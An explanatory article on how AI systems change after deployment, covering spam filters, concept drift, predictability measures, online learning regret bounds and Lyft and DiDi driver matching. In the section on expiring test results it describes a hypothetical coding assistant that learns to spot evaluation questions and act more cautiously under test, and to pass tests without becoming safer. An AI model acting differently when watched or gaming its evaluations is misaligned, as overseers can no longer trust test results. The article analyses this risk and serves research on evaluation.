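# Risks of online learning, retraining and upgrades in deployed AI, and of its interactions with people and other machines

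## How AI systems change after release

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often change after release. Developers rewrite parts of them, train new versions on newer data, or let them keep learning from the people who use them. These changes can fix faults and keep a system up to date. But developers do much of their safety testing before *deployment*, the period when a system is in real use, so the results may no longer apply once the system changes. People and other programs also react to what a system does, which changes the situations it encounters next.

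The ways an AI system can change, and how visible those changes are, depend on how it works internally. Spam filters are a useful example because programmers have built them in both of the main ways and spam keeps changing.

### Written rules and learned numbers

A *rule-based system* is a program whose behaviour follows from instructions and settings that people wrote. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes how the programmer Paul Graham first spent about six months writing one to filter his email. It looked for individual features of spam, such as an opening "Dear Friend" or a subject line all in capitals. Searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam). The last few percent were hard to catch because stricter filters also caught more legitimate mail.

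A *learning-based system* is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, that is, numbers fitted to data. For his second filter Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. Leaving aside some limits for rare and one-sided words, the filter gives a word the spam probability

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{2g/n_g + b/n_b}$$

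where $b$ and $g$ are the word's counts in spam and in legitimate mail, and $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of messages in the two piles. The factor of 2 tilts the filter towards letting mail through, because losing a real message costs a user more than seeing a piece of spam. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

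$$P = \frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i + \prod (1-p_i)}$$

Anything above 0.9 counts as spam. In Graham's mail "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence would come out at 0.9603/(0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives, though this was his own mail, judged by a filter fitted to his own mail. (He did not claim the idea. In an interview with USENIX he said that earlier filters of this type had not worked very well.)

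The spam filter learned from word counts, without a hand-written rule, that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, is as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. But people chose the factor of 2 and the threshold of 0.9, so even a learned filter has hand-written settings, which developers can change without new data.

In a neural network, the type of program behind today's chatbots, *weights* do the job of Graham's word probabilities. The network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and *training* adjusts them. A training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. A large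 language model (LLM) is a very large network that developers train mostly to predict text. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves acceptably.

LLM weights are much harder to interpret than Graham's table, where anyone can see that "sexy" scores 0.99. Even a specialist would struggle to work out from the weights alone what a model was trained to do, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. This is a large part of why developers have to test a changed network to find out what the change did.

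### Four ways to change

An *upgrade* is a change that developers make to code, rules, settings, prompts (the standing instructions an LLM receives as text) or connected components. *Retraining* produces a new version in a separate round of training, from scratch or from the old weights, which developers then release. *Online learning* updates a system in small steps from the data it meets while in use. A system can also store notes that alter its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In the spam filter the four look like this:

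| | Who decides | How often | What changes | Test before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Developers | Irregularly, when they have a fix or a new feature | Code, rules or settings, e.g. a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.9 | Possible, and usual |
| Retraining | Developers, or an automatic trigger that they set up | Often monthly to yearly, sometimes far more often | All the word probabilities, after a fresh count on newer mail | Normally yes, since the new version can wait until it passes |
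| Online learning | Users, through what they click; developers fix only the update formula | After each message or small batch | Some word probabilities, usually by a little | Rarely, since each change takes effect at once |
| Stored notes | Users, or the program itself | At any moment | A list that the filter consults, e.g. of trusted senders | Rarely |

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that process personal data, says that many organisations combine full retraining every month or year with smaller, urgent updates. Monitoring software can also start retraining automatically when performance drops, so the chapter stresses the need for version records, automated tests and a way to restore the previous version.

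Graham's own proposal comes close to online learning. He wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail, so that each deletion would add a message to one of two piles and update the filter's probabilities, by an amount the designer would have to choose. One user of a similar filter, in Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, reported 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. That is only one person's mailbox, but it shows the appeal of a filter that adapts to its user without any work by the software company. Because the filter changes on its own, nobody at the company has looked at the version this user now has.

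Graham's whitelist, a list of every address the user has written to, is a stored note. Similarly, when a chatbot seems to remember a user, the program has saved information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up. The difference between a stored note and a weight change matters most when something goes wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from such a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

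The line between retraining and online learning is blurry, since retraining every hour looks much like learning in use. A practical way to distinguish them is to check whether there is a finished version that someone could examine before it reaches users.

### Drift

Developers accept the risks of changing a system largely because the world changes anyway. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) formally defines drift as a difference between two times in $p_t(X,y)$, the joint probability distribution of inputs $X$ and their correct labels $y$ at time $t$. Since $p_t(X,y) = p_t(X)\,p_t(y \mid X)$, a change in either factor can cause drift.

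When $p(X)$ changes, the inputs have changed. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* collects examples from the years when filters had begun to scan message text and spammers had begun to write "v.ia.g.ra". A human reader would still recognize this as spam, so the correct answer has not changed. But Graham's filter splits the word at the dots into fragments it has probably never counted, and it gives any unknown word a spam probability of 0.4, which is mild evidence that the message is legitimate.

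When $p(y \mid X)$ changes, so do the correct answers. Fawcett notes that "nigeria" was not a strong sign of spam until a wave of letters offered strangers a share of a Nigerian bank account. In an invented example, the word has occurred 4 times in Graham's legitimate mail and twice in his spam. If he has equal numbers of legitimate and spam messages, the word's spam probability is 2/(8 + 2), or 0.2, because his formula doubles the legitimate count. After 198 scam letters that each mention the word once, the probability is 200/208, or 0.96, if the two totals stay about equal. A filter that stopped updating its counts before the scam would still treat "nigeria" as evidence that a message was legitimate.

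This example depends on what counts as the input. Someone reading the whole letter would have called it spam in any year, so the right answer has changed only for a filter that looks at single words. A clearer case is a newsletter that a reader wants in March but no longer wants by June, since the right answer changes while the message stays the same.

The distinction matters because changed inputs are easier to notice than changed answers. An operator can detect changed inputs without labels by counting strange fragments. Changed answers typically show up only in labelled data, which for a spam filter means waiting for users to mark messages as spam or not. The two changes can also occur together, and Fernando and Komninos (2026) note in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* that the expected error may then rise, fall or stay the same. They add that when only the answers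 have changed, there may be too few new examples to rebuild the model, so developers can mix old and new data and weight the two differently.

Drift also varies in speed. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which old and new patterns appear together for a while, and incremental drift, in which patterns change slightly at every step. Old patterns can also return. In the 2002 spam that Fawcett charted, the word "christmas" surged late in the year, and he presumed that it would do so every year. A filter that adapts quickly to recent mail may have to relearn such a pattern each time it returns. Fawcett also estimated that spam ranged from about 67% to 99% of a user's weekly mail over that year.

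### Why a system that never changes can get worse

A spam filter with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same message, but its accuracy can fall as the messages change. *SpamDam* (2024) tested older detection models on text-message spam that people reported in later quarters, and found that the share the models caught fell over time. Hand-written rules have the same weakness, and *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (2024) criticizes them for depending on someone to rewrite them as spammers change tactics.

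Spam is an extreme case of drift because part of the change is deliberate. Spammers change their messages to get past filters, so a filter's success can lead to its becoming less accurate. Graham compared most earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. A fixed system may keep working well for years if its inputs hold steady and nobody is trying to beat it.

The usual problem with LLMs is that they lack information about recent events. A coding assistant trained in January has no information in its weights about a software library released in March. Developers address this by connecting the model to search tools or databases, or by updating the model itself, which can cost millions of dollars, according to Inc. Russia. Mistakes also persist after release. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that accumulate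 logs and documents but are often no better on day 500 than on day one.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, release

Most LLM developers update their models in separate rounds. They train a model, freeze it (stop updating the weights), evaluate it for abilities and dangers, and release it. Users' conversations do not change its weights, but the developer may collect feedback from them and use it to train a new version, which is then evaluated and released. The Oxford Martin piece notes that evaluation results stay valid until the next update, because users get the same model that evaluators tested. It acknowledges that outsiders have little information about how often companies update the model behind a given name.

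At the end of 2025, few deployed AI systems learned while in use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that most deployed generative systems did not update their weights while in use.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 still describe developers releasing AI models as numbered versions and testing them first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #188* that OpenAI had withdrawn its planned GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures (failures to behave as its developers intended), so evaluation could still stop a release. Google published a safety report alongside Gemini 4 Argon in October (*AI #190*), and OpenAI's 6.2 models had a model card, a document on a model's properties and test results, by late November (*AI #196*).

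The time between versions has become very short. Headlines gathered by Last Week in AI (2026) date the launch of GPT-6 Sol to 22 September and that of GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. Cursor, a company that makes coding assistants, updates its Composer model far more often. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described in March 2026 how it turns users' interactions into a training signal, and Cursor itself advertises a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Each checkpoint is a separate version, so this is still retraining, but five hours leaves little time for the sort of evaluation that outside experts carry out.

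Models that rewrite their own weights are still confined to research. In November, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covered a preprint in which a mid-sized model edited some of its weights, at best raising its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every model made in this way.

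Freezing a model's weights also leaves the rest of the product open to change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, for instance, with safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A developer can change this routing in an upgrade without changing any weights. Testing the Opus 5.5 weights alone reveals little about how the product answers a cybersecurity question, because Opus 4.8 answers it.

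## What makes a system's behaviour unpredictable

A user who doesn't know that Anthropic routes cybersecurity questions from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 may find the answer oddly weak, even though the product is working as its developers intended. A user who has read about the routing can predict which model will answer. Behaviour can therefore be surprising without being a fault, and whether it surprises someone depends on what they already knew.

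*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines *predictability* as the degree to which one can say, at the time of deployment, what an AI system will do. The definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. The report argues that even if the developers made no detectable mistakes, a system in use may produce formally correct but unwanted outcomes that nobody could have foreseen at deployment.

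Graham's whitelist of the user's correspondents could produce an outcome of this kind. If a user replies to a scam email to tell the sender to stop, the sender's address goes onto the list, and the filter then lets all of that sender's scams through. The rule has worked as written. A careful designer might have foreseen this case, but the whitelist is one short rule, and a large system has far more such cases than anyone can check.

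### Who predicts, what they predict and how far ahead

In January 2026 Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, proposed a way to turn the "degree" in such definitions into a number. They do not try to predict everything a system does. A passenger in a self-driving car has no need to foresee each turn of the wheel, only whether the car will arrive safely. Safe arrival is an example of what they call a *validity indicator*, a measurable outcome that people care about. Their measure of unpredictability is

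$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\le t}),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here $H_{\le t}$ is the record up to time $t$ of the system, its users, its tasks and the results. $V_{t+h}$ is the validity indicator at time $t+h$, $\hat p$ is a forecast of it, and $v$ is its actual value. $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts, commonly the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). $F$ is the set of predictors available under some limit on data or computing power. $Q$ is the average penalty of the best predictor in that set, and a perfectly predictable system has a $Q$ of 0.

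The choice of $F$ makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One car's success depends mostly on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two depend on both. The last two show no simple pattern with either feature. Suppose, to simplify further, that the first car always copes with roads up to a certain windingness and always fails beyond that. A forecaster who knows only the average will say 62.5% before every trip, for an average penalty of 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23, while one who looks at the map gets 0 for the same car. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), makes the general point that some things look unpredictable only until a new method or more effort reveals a pattern.

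People are rather poor at predicting whether LLMs will succeed at a task. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues summarize, participants estimated whether an AI system would succeed at various tasks. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. The participants judged the AI as they would judge a person, so they distrusted it after one mistake on a question that seemed easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question.

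A fairly small program did better on a narrower problem. It estimated the chance that each of four versions of the LLM GPT-3 would succeed at a given data-formatting task, before that version ran. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Nearly half of the failures were therefore foreseeable, at least to someone with past results and the time to fit a model to them.

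Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary users cannot be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, while developers could foresee more of it through testing but currently have little incentive to do so. In one lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and stepped in when its Autopilot software made a mistake, but the jury did not accept this. Whether a harm was "unforeseeable" therefore depends partly on how much testing the developer chose to do.

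Predictability also depends on the choice of validity indicator. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that should sort complaints among five departments but sends every complaint to the same one, which is right for 15% of them. Anyone can predict where this program will send a complaint, but predicting whether it will be right requires working out where the complaint belongs, which is the task the program was meant to do. The whitelist raises a similar difficulty. If the indicator is whether the filter follows its rule, the filter is perfectly predictable, but the measurement misses the scam letters. They are counted only if the indicator measures what the user wanted.

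The horizon $h$ matters especially for systems that change. A forecast of a chatbot's next answer concerns the program running now, while a forecast of its answers in six months also has to account for any new weights, settings and user habits.

### Error, randomness and opacity

People often call a system unpredictable when they mean that it is unreliable, random or hard to understand. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, and without being unpredictable.

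If a programmer accidentally swaps "above 0.9" and "below 0.9" in a spam filter, the filter will misclassify nearly every message, but anyone who reads the rule can predict what it will do. Similarly, a system that always fails has a $Q$ of 0, so predictability alone has little value. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a balance between predictability and expected validity.

A program can use randomness and still be predictable. Some common methods of sorting names alphabetically choose at random which name to start from, but they produce the same list every time. When randomness does affect the outcome, it limits how well anyone can predict it. If a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing known beforehand separates the successes from the failures, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of success each time. That forecast has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, which more computing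 power cannot reduce.

An opaque system, one whose workings people cannot follow, can still be predictable. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate properties of military AI, which should do what people expect and do so for intelligible reasons. For example, a neural network with fixed weights whose only input is ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible inputs. A tester can record the output for each one and then predict every response without knowing what the weights mean. This does not work for an LLM because nobody can try every possible prompt.

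### A fixed rule that is hard to predict

Unpredictability can also occur without error, randomness or opacity. Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

$$x \rightarrow 4x(1-x)$$

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225. Each step is simple arithmetic and involves no chance. But two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion lead to completely different sequences after roughly 33 steps.

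The reason becomes clear if one writes $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$. Then

$$4\sin^2\theta\,(1-\sin^2\theta) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta)$$

so each step simply doubles the angle, and after $n$ steps $x_n = \sin^2(2^n\theta_0)$. Any error in the starting angle doubles as well. The error in $x$ itself grows unevenly, since a step can shrink a small gap almost to nothing or stretch it nearly fourfold, but on average it also doubles. An initial gap of $10^{-10}$ becomes about $2^{33} \times 10^{-10}$, or 0.86, which is nearly the full range of $x$.

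A forecaster here has the complete rule and even a formula for the value at any step, and lacks only a precise enough starting value. Better measurement helps surprisingly little, because each extra decimal digit extends the forecast by only about 3.3 steps. Forecasting 66 steps ahead instead of 33 requires knowing the starting value to one part in $10^{20}$ instead of $10^{10}$. An ordinary computer carries about sixteen digits, so after fifty-odd steps its results no longer follow the true sequence because of rounding errors.

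Some questions about the rule are still easy to answer, though. In the long run, for almost any starting value, $x$ spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Someone who needs only these proportions can forecast them for step one million, even though they cannot forecast the value at step 50. Predictability here depends on the question and the horizon, as it does in the formula for $Q$. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that, without randomness, the unpredictability of AI systems could in principle approach zero with enough data, time and other resources, but that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

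Fixed rules therefore do not guarantee predictability, but not every program with fixed rules behaves like this one. Small differences double here because each output becomes the next input. A frozen spam filter scores each message separately, so a small difference in one message has no effect on the next. Outputs also become inputs when an AI agent (a system that takes actions over several steps) builds on its own earlier results, and when fixed programs react to one another. Whether small differences grow in these cases depends on the particular system, so someone has to check.

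### How a test result expires

Developers normally rely on tests to predict what a system will do. Test results describe the system as it was when tested, under the conditions of the test. Once the system or those conditions change, the results may no longer hold.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months it picks up attack techniques from security researchers legitimately discussing them. Some users, many of them professionals with a good reason to ask, push back when it refuses a request, so the updates gradually make it refuse less often. Nobody has attacked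 it or decided to change its policy. The evaluators tested CodeBot before these updates, so their report no longer describes the model people are using.

The first premise contains an assumption that is easy to miss. The tester of the ten-switch network can try every input, but CodeBot's evaluators try a tiny sample of possible requests and assume that the rest would go much the same way. Their result was therefore a forecast from the start, and later changes add to its uncertainty.

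Oxford Martin's third scenario casts more doubt on this premise. CodeBot might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of evaluations and respond to them more cautiously. Its behaviour in tests would then differ from its behaviour in ordinary use. In the essay CodeBot acquires this habit after release, but if a model had it before release, its test results would be misleading even if its weights never changed again. Continuous testing is not a simple solution for a model that learns in use either, because the model also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them without becoming any safer.

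On the second premise, the essay concentrates on changes to the system and overlooks drift, which can also make a frozen model's test results out of date. If someone discovers a serious flaw in a software library that a frozen CodeBot routinely recommends, CodeBot will give the same advice as before, but the claim that it "writes secure code by default" will no longer be true.

### Do small changes preserve behaviour?

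One objection is that most changes are small, and small changes usually leave behaviour much as it was. Adding one message to Graham's piles of about 4,000 barely changes the probability of a common word. If every change invalidated every test, a software company would have to redo all its testing after fixing a typo.

Some evidence supports a version of this objection that concerns conditions. Zhou and colleagues report results from ADeLe, a framework that rates test questions by how much of various abilities they require. A program trained on those ratings and on past results predicted which questions 15 LLMs would answer correctly. Given a random success and a random failure, it rated the success as more likely about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 81% on unfamiliar kinds. Guessing would give 50%. The typical error in its stated probabilities rose from about 1 percentage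 point to about 2. The forecasts were therefore slightly worse on new kinds of task but still useful. However, the LLMs did not change between the two comparisons, and the program predicted correct answers rather than refusals of dangerous requests, so the result provides little evidence about CodeBot.

For a system that does change, the objection needs some limits to hold. Suppose the system gives an input $x$ a score and acts if the score passes a threshold. Let $m$ be the distance between the score and the threshold at the time of the test, $w$ the tested weights and $w'$ the current ones. If moving the weights by a distance $d$ can never move the score by more than $Ld$, then the decision is certain to stay the same as long as

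$$L\,\lVert w' - w\rVert < m$$

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total distance between the tested version and the current one, because small steps in the same direction add up. If a filter has a threshold of 0.9 and each update moves a score by at most 0.0001, it takes at least 500 updates to change the verdict on a message that scores 0.95, but a single update can change it for a message that scores 0.9001. CodeBot would receive thousands of updates in a short time, so a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every update and still end up with a model far from the one the evaluators tested.

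The sensitivity $L$ also needs a limit that holds for the inputs the system will meet, including untested ones. If outputs affect later inputs, as in the rule that doubles its errors, the developer must also limit how much a small difference can grow over many steps.

How a system usually behaves is also a poor guide to its safety, because the dangerous requests may be rare. If fewer than one in a thousand requests to CodeBot are for malware, an update could reverse most of its refusals and still leave 99.9% of its answers unchanged. Oxford Martin points out that learning about ordinary coding could overwrite the weights behind refusals, because nothing separates them from the weights behind other abilities.

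The essay suggests that developers monitor the mechanisms inside the network that produce refusals. If researchers had identified, for example, 50 internal features that implement refusal, a program could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a change before it affected the model's behaviour. According to the essay, such tools did not yet exist in January 2026, and there was no mature theory of how far a model can drift before it needs another evaluation.

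## Online learning and the flexibility it buys

There is still no theory of CodeBot's drift, but mathematicians have a theory for the related question of how much a system loses by learning as it goes instead of starting with the right settings. Its main result limits the total loss over many rounds, but some rounds can still be very bad.

### Online gradient descent

The basic method is *online gradient descent*, which Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced. One of the examples that Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives for this kind of learning is a spam filter with one weight for every word in the dictionary. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message. A positive total means legitimate mail and a negative total means spam. For each message the program then goes through the same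 steps:

1. It classifies the message with its current weights.
2. It receives the correct label (+1 for legitimate, −1 for spam) and calculates a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong it was.
3. It works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
4. If the new weights fall outside a permitted range, it replaces them with the nearest permitted ones.

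Suppose "meeting" has a weight of 0.2 and "invoice" 0.1. A message with both words and no other weighted words scores 0.3 and reaches the inbox, but the user marks it as spam. If the label for spam is −1 and the loss is the squared difference between score and label, the slope of the loss for each of the two weights is 2 × (0.3 + 1) = 2.6. With a step size of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.26, to −0.06 and −0.16. The same message would now score −0.22 and go to the spam folder. A message whose only weighted word is "meeting" would also go there, even though the user has never marked such a message as spam.

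### Regret

Researchers usually judge such a learner by its *regret*, its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) - \min_{w \in K} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w)$$

Here $w_t$ is the vector of weights in round $t$, $f_t$ is the loss function for that round, and $K$ is the set of permitted weights. The benchmark is the single filter that someone would pick after seeing all $T$ messages, if they had to use it for all of them.

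Zinkevich's bound, as Hazan states it, is

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tfrac{3}{2}\, G D \sqrt{T}$$

for a learner whose step size in round $t$ is $D/(G\sqrt{t})$. $D$ is the largest distance between any two permitted sets of weights, and $G$ is the steepest slope the loss can have. The bound assumes that $K$ is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), that every loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), and that the learner sees the whole loss function after each choice. It assumes nothing about where the messages come from. A spammer could even write them in response to the filter's current weights.

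The proof is short, and it shows what the step size does. Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, uses a fixed step size $\eta$ and follows the distance between the learner's weights and the best fixed weights $w^*$. Each step satisfies

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2 \le \lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,\big(f_t(w_t)-f_t(w^*)\big) + \eta^2 G^2$$

So whenever the learner does much worse than $w^*$, the step brings it closer to $w^*$. The squared distance starts at $D^2$ or less and cannot fall below zero, so this cannot go on indefinitely. Adding up all the rounds gives

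$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2 T}{2}$$

Larger steps shrink the first term, because the learner reaches good weights sooner, but increase the second, because it adjusts too much to each example. Setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ balances the two and gives a total of $DG\sqrt{T}$.

If we choose units so that $GD = 1$, the losses from any two choices in a single round differ by at most 1. By Hazan's version of the bound, the learner's excess loss is at most 15 after 100 rounds and 150 after 10,000, so the bound on the average excess per round falls from 0.15 to 0.015. Hazan also shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this square-root growth by more than a constant factor.

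### What the bound does not promise

An excess loss of 150 over 10,000 rounds could come from 150 messages that the filter got as wrong as possible and the best fixed filter got right. The bound does not limit which messages these are. One could be a job offer, and good performance on later messages would not recover it.

The benchmark can also be poor. A reader may want a newsletter for the first half of the year but not the second. Any fixed verdict on it is then wrong half the time, so a filter that is also wrong half the time has no regret. This is a problem because drift is the main reason to learn online. Zinkevich's *Online Convex Programming* gives a partial answer by comparing the learner with a benchmark that may change. The bound then depends on how far the benchmark moves in total, and if it moves too much, no useful bound is possible.

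The assumption that the learner sees the whole loss function often fails as well. A spam filter that deletes suspected spam before anyone reads it gets no feedback on which deleted messages were legitimate. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *gradient descent without a gradient*, studied learners that see only the loss of the choice they made, and proved a bound on expected regret that grows with $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 instead of 100.

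A learner with such limited feedback needs *exploration*, which means trying actions partly to learn their results. To check whether it is wrong about "invoice", the filter has to deliver some messages it classifies as spam, and one of those may contain a malicious link. The bound includes any resulting harm only as one more loss in the average. It has no separate category for actions too dangerous to try, so a developer has to exclude those another way, for instance by leaving them out of the permitted set.

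Finally, neural network losses are generally not convex, so the bound does not apply to chatbots or coding assistants. Evidence for these systems has to come from experiments.

### Speed and exposure to bad data

The trade-off in Kakade's proof is easiest to see in a learner with a single number. Let $m$ be an estimate of some quantity, $x$ the latest observation and $\alpha$ the step size:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(x - m)$$

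This is online gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(m-x)^2$. Suppose the true value has been 0 for a long time, so that $m$ is 0, and then jumps to 10. Each accurate observation multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha$. After ten steps, the error is about 3.5 (10 × 0.9¹⁰) with a step size of 0.1 and about 0.01 (10 × 0.5¹⁰) with a step size of 0.5.

Suppose $m$ has settled at 10 and a faulty sensor reports 100. The slow learner's estimate rises by 9, to 19, and the fast learner's by 45, to 55. The setting that lets a system adapt quickly to a real change also makes it react strongly to a false one, because a single observation looks the same in both cases.

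The fast learner does recover sooner. After ten more accurate readings it is off by about 0.04, and the slow one by about 3.1. The errors over all later rounds add up to exactly 90 for both learners, so the step size only determines how the damage is spread over time. In many applications, though, one large error is worse than many small ones. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the total harm is about 426 for the slow learner and 2,700 for the fast one.

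Ordinary noise has a similar effect. If readings are accurate on average but scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the slow learner's estimate keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 0.46, and the fast learner's with about 1.15. If the true value never changes, a fixed estimate of 10 is more accurate than either.

The shrinking steps in Zinkevich's bound don't suit changing data very well. By round 10,000 the step is a hundredth of its original size, so a learner that has run for a long time reacts slowly to a new kind of spam. Developers who expect drift therefore tend to keep the step size from shrinking to zero, and accept that the model will keep fluctuating.

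### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, used a rule of the same form to decide which driver should pick up which passenger. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by current or former Lyft employees, describes the system and its tests. The system uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to get more reward. The pandemic had upset the balance between drivers and passengers, and Lyft wanted a matching system that could adapt to local conditions.

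The program keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. After each match it updates

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

where $r$ is the fare, $s'$ the driver's situation at the destination, $d$ the length of the trip and $\gamma$ a factor that makes later earnings count for less. The fare plus the discounted value of the destination takes the place of the observation $x$. If the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225, and a driver there gets a $45 trip to a part of San Francisco worth $200, then with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting the Oakland estimate rises by $2, to $227. (Lyft's actual step size may be quite different.)

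Every few seconds, the program considers all waiting passengers and available drivers together and chooses the matches that add most to drivers' expected earnings. It can therefore favour a trip to an airport that is short of drivers. In Miami, its estimates of those earnings rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to near the previous week's level in the last two days of that week, without anyone retraining the program.

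Lyft couldn't test the new matcher by using it for half of its passengers, because both halves share the same drivers, and a better distribution of drivers would help the comparison group too. So in 2021 it switched whole regions back and forth between the new and old matchers for a month. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the team had to leave more time between switches than usual.

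With the new matcher, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by passengers fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five stars rose by 1%. Lyft put the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, "based on our internal estimation models". These are all Lyft's own results. The switching design makes it fairly convincing that the new matcher was better than the old one. But the old matcher took little account of where a trip would leave the driver, while the new one did take account of this and also kept learning. The test cannot show how much each difference contributed. Lyft would have had to run a copy of the new matcher with frozen estimates to find out.

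The Chinese company DiDi came closer to this comparison. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, simulated three cities over three days with real data, and compared two online learners with a neural network that DiDi had trained on past trips and then left unchanged. All three look ahead. The figures show how much they raised drivers' total income over a matcher that only minimizes pickup distance:

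| | Trained, then frozen | Older online learner | Newer online learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| City I | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| City II | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| City III | 3.1% | 2.9% | 4.2% |

Each online learner beat the frozen network in two cities and lost to it in the third. Some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between days, and the network's design also differed from the learners'. Even so, the table suggests that much of the gain over a short-sighted matcher comes from looking ahead, which a frozen system can do too.

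DiDi then tested the newer learner for two weeks in five real cities, alternating with a short-sighted matcher every three hours. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% on average, weighted by the number of requests, but fell by 0.7% in one of the two small cities. The share of completed trips dropped in both small cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the short-sighted method already works well where drivers and passengers are sparse. They also report that, because the learner starts from scratch, its estimates are unreliable early in the day, when few trips have come in. Their program therefore shifts weight from the immediate fare to the learned values as the day goes on.

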